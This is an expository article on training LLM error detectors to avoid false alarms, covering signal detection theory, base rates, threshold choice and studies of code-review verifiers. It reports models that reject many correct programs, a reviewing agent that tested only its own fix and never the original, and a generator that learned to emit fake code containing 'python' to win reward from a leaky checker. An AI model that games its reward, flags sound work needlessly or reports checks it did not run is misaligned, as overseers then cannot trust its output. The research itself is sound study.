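# Training error detectors that stay silent when there is no error: false alarms, calibration and generalisation

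## What an error detector does and what counts as a false alarm

An error detector is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or a report, and reports whether it contains an error, usually naming the error. Demand for such models has grown because AI systems can write candidate proofs and programs faster than experts can check them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that experts lose time on every faulty candidate the detector accepts, and that rejecting a sound one may mean losing a discovery, since sound candidates are rare on hard problems. A false alarm occurs when the detector reports an error in sound work.

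A school problem is enough to show the task. Find every real number x with x² = 3x. Two students hand in these solutions:

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract 3x from both sides: x² − 3x = 0. | Write the equation as x · x = 3 · x. |
| 2 | Factor: x(x − 3) = 0. | Divide both sides by x: x = 3. |
| 3 | A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so x = 0 or x = 3. | The only solution is x = 3. |

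Solution A is correct, but solution B has an error in step 2, where it divides by x. This is allowed only when x is not zero, and zero is a solution. For solution B, a detector can return a verdict (there is an error), a location (step 2) and an explanation (the division loses the solution x = 0). For solution A, it should return only the verdict "no error".

Not every detector returns all of this. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, requires only the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. It uses the earliest because later steps are hard to judge. Step 3 of solution B, for example, follows correctly from step 2. Counting false alarms requires only the verdict, but *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also scores the explanation separately, since a detector can be right that a solution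 is flawed and wrong about the flaw. It may have named an invented error, which does not exist in the work, or a trivial one, which is real but harmless.

### Four outcomes and their rates

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are faulty.

| | Detector flags | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 160 detections | 40 misses | 200 |
| Faultless work | 80 false alarms | 720 correct silences | 800 |

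The detection rate is the share of faulty work that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless work that it flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all work that is faulty, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. If all 160 flags on faulty work do so, precision is 160 of 240, or 67%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. It equals bD / (bD + (1 − b)F), where b is the base rate, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If the same detector checks 1,000 solutions of which only 20 are faulty, it will produce 16 detections and 98 false alarms. Precision falls to 14%, so about six out of seven flags are false alarms. How much that matters depends on how the flags are used. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), on translating mathematics into computer-checkable form, accepts a fairly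 high flagging rate on the grounds that auditing agents can sort out the false alarms afterwards.

Nie and colleagues point out that a detector can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms when most solutions are faulty. If 95 of 100 solutions are faulty, a detector that flags all 100 is 95% accurate but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring accuracy separately on faulty and faultless work and taking the harmonic mean, which is zero if either accuracy is zero.

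### Papers that count the other way

All the rates above treat "error present" as the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses the term in the same way, for the rejection of a valid proof. Many papers instead treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false positive is a miss. For example, in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verifiers, the 33.6% false positives of one language-model verifier are wrong answers that it accepted.

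As a human baseline, Recchia and colleagues measured how well a single clinician judged 222 model-written answers to hard medical questions, of which 62 were correct and 160 were flawed. With "correct" as the positive class, they report a recall of 0.919, a specificity of 0.444 and a precision of 0.390. These figures and the class sizes are enough to calculate the underlying counts.

| "Correct" is positive | "Error present" is positive | Clinician |
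|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (1 − recall) | False-alarm rate | 5 of 62, or 8.1% |
| True negative rate (specificity) | Detection rate | 71 of 160, or 44.4% |
| False positive rate | Share of faulty work missed | 89 of 160, or 55.6% |
| Negative predictive value | Precision of flags | 71 of 76, or 93% |

The published precision of 0.390 is easy to misread because it is the share of *accepted* answers that were correct. When the clinician objected, the answer was flawed 93% of the time.

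Nie and colleagues also treat valid work as the positive class. Their stated aim is to maximise the true negative rate while keeping the false negative rate under a limit, which means catching as much faulty work as possible without flagging more than a set share of valid work.

### Hard cases

Work counts as faultless when it contains no error that matters for the task. Nie and colleagues note that a small slip could cause a severe accident in production but be acceptable in the sketch of a proof. Variations on the x² = 3x problem show when the standard of the task determines whether work is faultless and when it does not.

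Suppose a student's entire solution is "x² = 3x, so x = 0 or x = 3". The factoring is missing, but any reader who knows school algebra can supply it, so flagging the omission is normally a false alarm, unless the task told the student to show every step. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of model-written proofs, gave its judges a similar rule. A proof could skip a step that follows without much reasoning, but it failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious. The models had been told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model could not derive any step it wrongly called trivial.

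Automatic checkers often misjudge what counts as an error. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that their verifier for olympiad solutions sometimes reported gaps "only slightly beyond trivial statements", which mathematicians would not call gaps. They base this on long use and give no figures. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that does the same. It also marks down correct proofs that open with a wrong attempt the model later abandoned, which is a false alarm when the task is to judge the final argument. Checkers can also be too lenient. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a manual review of 17 disputed verdicts found ten solutions that the checker had passed despite a missing important step, and two that it had rejected for using a similar argument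 several times.

Flagging an unusual but valid method is a false alarm unless the task forbids that method. For example, a student could note that x = 0 works, set that case aside, and then divide by x to get x = 3. The division that makes solution B wrong is valid here because the student has already dealt with x = 0. The risk of a false alarm is greatest when the checker has a reference solution to compare against. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) therefore treats the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", and a prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a similar warning.

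A flag raised only over style, such as a vague function name, is a false alarm unless the task includes a style guide.

Ambiguous tasks are harder because there may be no right verdict. If x is the side of a square field, zero is not a sensible answer and solution B is fine. If the problem doesn't say what x is, flagging solution B is correct on one reading and a false alarm on another. Researchers mostly remove such cases. Recchia and colleagues marked a sentence in their medical and language material as ambiguous when only one of two reviewers objected to it, and excluded those sentences from scoring. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, nearly all because the annotators could not agree. Removing these cases is reasonable, but it makes test sets less ambiguous than the work detectors will check in use, so false-alarm rates measured on them are probably too low.

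How a study treats ambiguous cases can also determine its main result. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested a checking agent on 11 valid proofs. The agent accepted eight but not the other three, which the paper attributes to unstated conventions of the field. The paper reports no arbitrary rejections of valid proofs. Counting all three as false alarms would give a rate of 27%, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion either way.

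Finally, a right answer may come from wrong reasoning. If the question were "What is the largest x with x² = 3x?", solution B would reach the correct answer, 3, by the same invalid division. Flagging it would be a false alarm if only the answer counts, but a correct detection if the reasoning counts, as it does in any proof. Huang and Yang's verifier prompt requires such solutions to be flagged.

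The choice matters a lot for hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). If a researcher labelled the Omni-MATH solutions by their final answers alone, a detector that judged the reasoning perfectly would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 52%.

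### Why silence has to be learned

Today's detectors build on the language models that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. These models wrote critiques of short summaries to help people judge them. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. All of these misleading summaries had flaws, so the test could not measure how often critiques turn people against good work. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Researchers later trained critics to help people review harder material. For example, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT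 to review computer code.

Saunders and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that can already predict text and trains it further on examples that pair an input with the desired output. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired output more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, including how often they raise an objection. If a model has learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text has flaws, its probability of "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", can serve as a score. Users can then flag only work that scores above a threshold they choose.

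Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, without written examples to copy. A reward function scores the outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For a detector, the reward can be a point for each verdict that matches a known label, or a score from a second model that predicts human ratings, as it was for CriticGPT. Nie and colleagues trained a "validator", a model that judges whether a single proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model makes several attempts at the same input and training favours those that score above the group's average.

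Both methods teach silence only if the examples include it or the reward favours it. In the critique task of Saunders and colleagues, the model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and every training example for that task began with "Yes", meaning there was something to criticise. The model also learned, from both good and bad answers, a separate yes-or-no score that could determine whether to request a critique. A developer who copied only the critique-writing part would get a model that always objects. A poorly designed reward has the same effect. If a detector gets one point for naming a real error and zero otherwise, correct silence scores no better than a false alarm, so the best strategy is to flag everything.

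A detector can be good at finding errors and still raise false alarms. It needs to find only one bad step to flag solution B, but to stay silent on solution A it must conclude that every step holds and that nothing important is missing. Training only on faulty solutions never rewards it for reaching that conclusion. Nie and colleagues therefore included valid solutions in the validator's training and labelled every error proposed in them as one to dismiss. They then set the threshold so that the system, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, raised no false alarms on the test problems. At that setting, it caught none of the faulty solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, before the training and 85.8% after it. The gain was much smaller on research-level problems, from 50.4% to 57.8%, and there was none on a third set. The training also included real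 errors, so the gains can't all be attributed to the valid solutions, and the figures are somewhat inflated because the thresholds were chosen on the test problems themselves.

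## Skill at telling good work from bad, and readiness to object

Nie and colleagues compared their validator before and after training at the same false-alarm rate, zero. If they had compared only detection rates, a rise could have meant either that the validator had become better at telling faulty work from faultless work or that it flagged more of everything. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the early 1950s from an idea that Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work. Fechner proposed that sensations vary at random from one trial to the next, so a person's mistakes show how well they can tell two stimuli apart.

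### Two distributions and a threshold

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard model. An observer receives evidence on each trial and answers "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. For an error detector, the evidence is how wrong a piece of work looks. Faulty work looks worse on average, but a valid proof by an unusual method can look suspicious, and a forbidden division by x can look like routine algebra. Across many pieces of work, the evidence therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, one for sound work and one, further to the right, for faulty work.

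The detection rate, H, is the share of the faulty curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the faultless curve above it. (H stands for "hit rate" and replaces the D of the earlier precision formula.) Lowering the threshold raises both rates. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

If both curves are normal distributions with the same spread, H and F are enough to work out how far apart they are. Let the faultless curve have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the faulty curve mean d′ and standard deviation 1. Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p below it, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. If a share F of the faultless curve lies above the threshold t, then t = −z(F). If a share H of the faulty curve lies above it, then t = d′ − z(H). Setting these equal gives

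d′ = z(H) − z(F).

This is the detector's sensitivity, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the detection rate.) A detector with a d′ of 0 can't tell faulty from faultless work at all. The position of the threshold, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the curves, t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

A negative c means the detector flags readily, and a positive c means it tends to stay silent. Some authors reverse the sign, as Wixted's tables do.

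Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty solutions and 20% of faultless ones before training, and 93% and 42% after it.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| After training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.48 | −0.20 | 1.68 | −0.64 |

A higher detection rate alone does not show that training improved a detector. The detector may simply flag work more readily, while its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell good work from bad, stays the same. Lowering the untrained detector's threshold would have had the same effect.

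Overall accuracy can also mislead. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and faultless solutions, this detector's accuracy falls from 80% to 75.5%, although it can still tell the two apart as well as before. Wixted gives a similar example from memory research, in which two people with the same d′ of 2.0 score 84% and 74%.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty. Remedies for this reluctance would fail if the inspectors were instead becoming less able to tell faulty items from good ones.

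### The ROC curve

A detector with a fixed sensitivity can still operate at many combinations of H and F, depending on its threshold. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots H against F for every threshold. The detector in the example has a curve that passes through these points:

| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 26% | 52% | 66% | 80% | 93% |

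Changing the threshold moves the detector along the curve, while greater sensitivity raises the curve. The area under the curve, 0.88 here, is the probability that the detector rates a random faulty solution as worse than a random faultless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector that returns a score gives a point on the ROC curve for each possible cut-off, while one that returns only a verdict gives a single point. When scores are available, the area under the curve is a safer measure than d′ because it does not require normal distributions. But two detectors' curves can cross, so the one with the larger area may be worse at very low false-alarm rates. If only those rates are acceptable in use, the test should compare detection rates there, as Nie and colleagues did.

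d′ also has a problem with small tests. It is undefined when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers commonly replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of cases. A detector that raises no false alarms on 25 faultless proofs gets F = 0.02, and one that raises none on 1,000 gets F = 0.0005. With H = 0.80, d′ is 2.90 in the small test and 4.13 in the large one. A small set of faultless work cannot show that a detector is very good.

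d′ can also mislead when the two curves have unequal spreads. If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the "noise" curve (here, faultless work) divided by that of the "signal" curve (faulty work). Equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 across the three. Suppose an error detector had a slope of 0.6 and passed through H = 0.80, F = 0.20, where d′ is 1.68. Raising its threshold until F = 0.05 would give H = 0.64 and a d′ of 2.00, with no change in the curves. A modest rise in d′ that comes with fewer flags may therefore be due only to a higher threshold.

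### Threshold shifts in language models

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that a model's threshold can shift unintentionally. They asked three open-weight models to judge correct and faulty solutions from ProcessBench. Some prompts included an earlier exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a different solution. In all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, this exchange lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length.

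Compared with no earlier exchange, the false-alarm rate of one model, Ministral-3-14B, fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its detection rate from 96.9% to 95.7%. Its d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.40 and its c from −1.18 to −1.02, so the model was less ready to flag errors and hardly any better at telling good work from bad. After correction for multiple tests, the change in c was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the change in d′ in none. A small gain in sensitivity is still possible, since the test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, and 13 of the 15 estimates of the change in d′ were positive. Unequal spreads could also produce mostly positive estimates.

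Greater leniency improved Ministral because it had been flagging far too much. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of its false alarms by hand, they judged 41 to be simply wrong. The two other models, both from the Qwen family, could also reason at length before answering. With reasoning on, their false-alarm rates started at only about 6%. The threshold still shifted, but the average of their accuracies on faulty and faultless work did not rise significantly. The effect is also not universal, since one of two Gemma models that the researchers had excluded, both of which barely responded to changes in the prompt, raised more false alarms after the repair exchange.

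Training can also move the threshold and leave sensitivity alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied decisions about when to act, which have the same structure as decisions about when to flag. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is wise. They trained four models in two ways:

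- **Imitation of a shifted copy.** Each model learned to match a copy of itself whose internal activations the researchers had pushed towards "yes". The models became readier to say "yes", with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose by one to five points, because all four had been too reluctant.
- **Training on correct answers.** Sensitivity rose in all four models and accuracy by 17 to 24 points. The threshold moved as well, to near neutral.

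The threshold shift from imitation carried over to six other benchmarks, but the sensitivity gained from correct answers did not do so reliably. If error detectors behave the same way, training on one kind of work could make a detector readier to object to all work, but better at telling good work from bad only within that kind. Dong and colleagues did not test error detection, so this is a conjecture.

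They also found that an apparent threshold for acting can be a habit of answering "No". To separate the two, they reversed the question and asked whether using the tool was a mistake. In four of the 16 models tested, the habit explained most of the reluctance to act. Asking a detector "Does this proof contain an error?" in one run and "Is this proof correct?" in another would provide the same check.

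### How the base rate determines precision

As the earlier formula shows, precision falls when errors are rare, and lowering F then helps far more than raising H. If 5% of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty, a detector with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 raises 45 true flags and 95 false alarms, so its precision is only 32%.

Before the detector reads a piece of work, the odds that the work is faulty are 5 to 95. A flag multiplies these odds by the hit rate H divided by the false-alarm rate F, which is 9 here, and gives 45 to 95. Raising H from 0.90 to its maximum of 1 would increase the multiplier by only a ninth. Lowering F can increase it much more, because F can fall close to 0.

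| H | F | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 30 | 9.5 | 76% |

Catching every error raises precision by only two points, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises it to 83%. But keeping H at 0.90 while F falls to 0.01 requires raising d′ from 2.6 to 3.6. The last row shows what the original detector could achieve with only a higher threshold. Its flags become far more reliable, but it misses 41% of the errors.

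The classic statement of this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would make 2 in every 100,000 records suspicious. If a system detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% would be real.

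Axelsson argued that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants. These suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

When most work is faulty, the main problem is missed errors rather than false alarms. Suppose 95% of 1,000 candidate proofs of a hard theorem are faulty, and the detector again has H = 0.90 and F = 0.10. It flags 855 faulty proofs and 5 sound ones, so precision is 99% even though 5 of the 50 sound proofs are lost. But it passes 95 faulty proofs along with 45 sound ones, so an expert has to read about three accepted proofs to find each sound one.

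### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a piece of work is faulty, given everything the detector has found. Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_fa, because it is a mistake only if the work is faultless. Staying silent has an expected cost of pC_miss. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)C_fa < pC_miss, that is, when

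p > C_fa/(C_fa + C_miss).

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the detector should flag work when an error is more likely than not. In software for a medical pump, a missed error might be 50 times as bad as a needless check, so the detector should flag at any probability of error above 1/51, or about 2%. If the detector is screening proofs of an open problem and will discard whatever it flags, losing a sound proof might be nine times as bad as letting a faulty one through to an expert, so it should flag only above 90%. Juries seem to make a similar adjustment. Stanislaw and Todorov report that juries require less evidence to convict when the penalty is mild.

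The rule needs a p that suits the setting, so a probability learned where half the work was faulty has to be corrected before it is used where only 5% is. The best position for the threshold between the two curves also depends on the base rate. The detector with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 has its threshold exactly midway, which at a base rate of 5% is best only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the best threshold gives H = 0.55 and F = 0.008, and the detector makes about 30 mistakes per 1,000 pieces of work instead of 100.

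Checking a flag takes time even when the flag is right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include this in the rule that guided OpenAI's automated code reviewer. They value a reported bug at the probability that it is real times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the probability that it is not real times the cost of a false alarm. With V for the cost of checking and S for the cost saved, a report is worth making when

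p > (C_fa + V)/(C_fa + S).

Suppose a false alarm loses 1 unit of value and catching a real bug saves 10. The reviewer should report anything with more than a 9% chance of being a real bug if checking the report loses nothing, but only above 27% if checking loses 2 units. If checking loses more than the bug would, no report is worthwhile, even when the reviewer is certain. That is why Trębacz and colleagues may not want to hear about a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

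They accepted missing somewhat more bugs to make the reports more reliable, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Instructions could move the reviewer's threshold, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Giving a GPT-5 model access to the whole code repository and letting it run code improved its sensitivity, so that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

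### False alarms when the detector supplies the reward

Developers also use detectors to supply the reward when they train a generator, the model that writes the work. A false alarm then withholds the reward from sound work, so the generator learns less from it or learns to avoid producing similar work.

If an attempt earns one point when the detector is silent and zero when it flags, sound work earns 1 − F on average and faulty work earns 1 − H. The difference, H − F, is the generator's average gain from doing sound rather than faulty work, and statisticians call it Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that J determines the direction and strength of the learning signal from a noisy checker. Faulty work dies out if J is positive and takes over if J is negative. If J is zero, as it is for a detector that flags everything, the generator learns nothing. Training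 the detector in the first example lowered its J from 0.60 to 0.51, which made it a worse source of reward.

This analysis assumes that the checker's errors are random, meaning equally likely whatever the work looks like. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the work, such as its format. A generator can learn to avoid or exploit a systematic error but not a random one. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, concludes that whether errors are random or systematic matters more than how often the checker is wrong.

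Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems. It reached 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps or includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. One study with both conditions found that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

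The effect of systematic false alarms depends on whether the generator can avoid them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a common format. The models first stopped using the format and then learned the task almost as well as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the models switched to Chinese.

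A generator can't avoid false alarms that depend on the problem itself. For one checker in the review, the false-alarm rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. If a generator makes eight attempts at a hard problem, only one is right, and the checker flags that one too, then all eight score zero and GRPO has no above-average attempt to reinforce. About half of the generator's rare correct attempts would be lost this way, on the problems where it most needs to learn.

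Systematic errors can also lower accuracy gradually. When researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, so that the checker rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Ordinary false alarms lower accuracy too, though by less. A model trained with a rule-based checker that rejected some right answers reached 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second model caught and reversed the wrongful rejections.

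Misses are usually more dangerous than false alarms, because a generator can learn to produce errors that the checker misses. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake code with arbitrary results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. Systematic misses don't always do such damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with program tests that let some bugs through. Nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run went to real bugs, but accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Misses do somewhat more harm than false alarms even when the checker's errors are random. In one comparison with J fixed at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

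These results give some support to Trębacz and colleagues, who accept over-sensitive checks during training but not in the reviewer that developers use. They warn that a generator trained too hard to pass such checks may become overly cautious or stylised, so they train the reviewer as a separate task. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

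## Finding fault too readily and approving too readily

A language model has a threshold for flagging errors even before it is trained as a detector, and studies disagree about whether that threshold is usually too low or too high. In one study of code review, a model rejected nine in ten correct programs. In a large study of models that grade answers, the best graders erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. The disagreement comes partly from which models were tested and partly from what the graders could see. Wrong labels also contributed, because they inflated the false alarms in the code study and may have inflated the misses in the grading study.

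### Correct programs that models reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used over 700 tasks from three test sets (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), and each task had one correct and one buggy program. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a corrected program as well. The table converts the paper's rates, which treat "correct" as the positive class.

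| Model | Prompt | HumanEval: false alarms | HumanEval: misses | MBPP: false alarms | MBPP: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| | + explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| | + explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% | 87.9% | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.7% | 10.3% |
| | + explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| | + explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% | 39.6% | 7.7% |
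| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| | + explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| | + explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict | 57.3% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 3.6% |
| | + explanation | 86.6% | 6.7% | 91.9% | 0.4% |
| | + explanation and fix | 84.1% | 6.1% | 88.2% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Verdict | 35.9% | 6.7% | 60.9% | 5.3% |
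| | + explanation | 31.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 7.1% |
| | + explanation and fix | 48.8% | 4.9% | 74.3% | 4.3% |

On QuixBugs, which has only 40 pairs, false alarm rates ranged from 25% to 53% with the verdict-only prompt and from 33% to 78% with the longest one. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, though it lowered Mistral's false alarm rate on all three sets. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised the rate for every model on every set.

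The longest prompt made the models worse reviewers in practice. GPT-4o's average accuracy on correct and buggy HumanEval programs fell from 86% to 63%. But its misses fell too, which suggests a lower threshold. The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and threshold position (c) can check this on the HumanEval figures:

| Model | d′, verdict only | d′, with explanation and fix | c, verdict only | c, with explanation and fix |
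|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.67 | −1.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.03 | 2.01 | −0.36 | −0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.61 | 2.86 | −0.67 | −1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | −0.57 | −1.27 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1.86 | 1.69 | −0.57 | −0.81 |

The threshold fell for all five models, while sensitivity rose for one and fell or stayed level for the others. With 164 programs of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, so most of the changes in d′ could be chance. GPT-4o's apparent loss of sensitivity depends on the correction for a miss rate of zero. If its d′ had stayed at 2.61, the expected number of misses among the 164 buggy programs would have been about 0.1, so it would probably still have missed none.

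The case is less clear for the two open-weight models, Llama and Mistral, whose d′ fell on all three test sets. Unequal spreads could explain a small fall, because d′ then drops as the threshold drops. They cannot explain Llama's result on QuixBugs, where false alarms rose from 52.5% to 77.5% and misses also rose, though by only one program. The figures therefore support a change of threshold in all five models, but the weakest may also have lost a little sensitivity.

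The layout of the longest prompt helps to explain why. It asks for "YES" or "NO" first, then for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is "NO". The model gives its verdict before writing the explanation, so it cannot use the explanation to decide, and the request for an explanation and a fix must itself have made "NO" more likely. Perhaps the extra steps suggest that "NO" is the expected answer, though Jin and Chen did not test this.

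They also sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false alarms. Nearly half (48%) were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

### The same test with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the reviewers of late 2026. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models from six companies, most of them the cheaper versions in their families. The table shows the averages for the original study and the new one, first with the original scoring and then after a check of the labels.

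| | Original five models | Six newer models, original scoring | Six newer models, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, verdict only | 41.9% | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| False alarms, with explanation and fix | 60.7% | 20.3% | 5.9% |
| Misses, verdict only | 11.5% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Misses, with explanation and fix | 7.9% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

With the original scoring, the newer models raised about a third as many false alarms. Many of the remaining false alarms came from wrong labels, because the rejected programs were labelled correct but turned out to be faulty. The corrected false-alarm rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for faults mainly in rejected programs, and some faulty programs that the models accepted probably still count as faultless. The last column also includes Java programs, which the original study did not use.

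The longer prompt still shifted the threshold, making these models somewhat more likely to flag a program. By the corrected rates, c goes from −0.27 with the verdict-only prompt to −0.42 with the longest one, while d′ goes from about 4.1 to 4.0. These models are much better than the older ones at telling good programs from bad. Even so, if one program in ten is buggy, about 35% of the flags from the longest prompt are false alarms at these rates.

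Stronger models were less affected by the request. The longest prompt raised the share of correct programs that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged by 7.8 points, to 18.6%, and the share that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged by 1.9 points, to 3.8%. These figures use labels from an earlier stage of the check, which still counted some faulty programs as correct. A pair of Qwen models showed the same pattern.

A recent and capable model can still raise many false alarms. A coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra flagged 26 of 143 correct HumanEval programs (18%) and missed none of the buggy ones. The agent could run code, but in 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running the fix can show that it works, but not that the original program fails.

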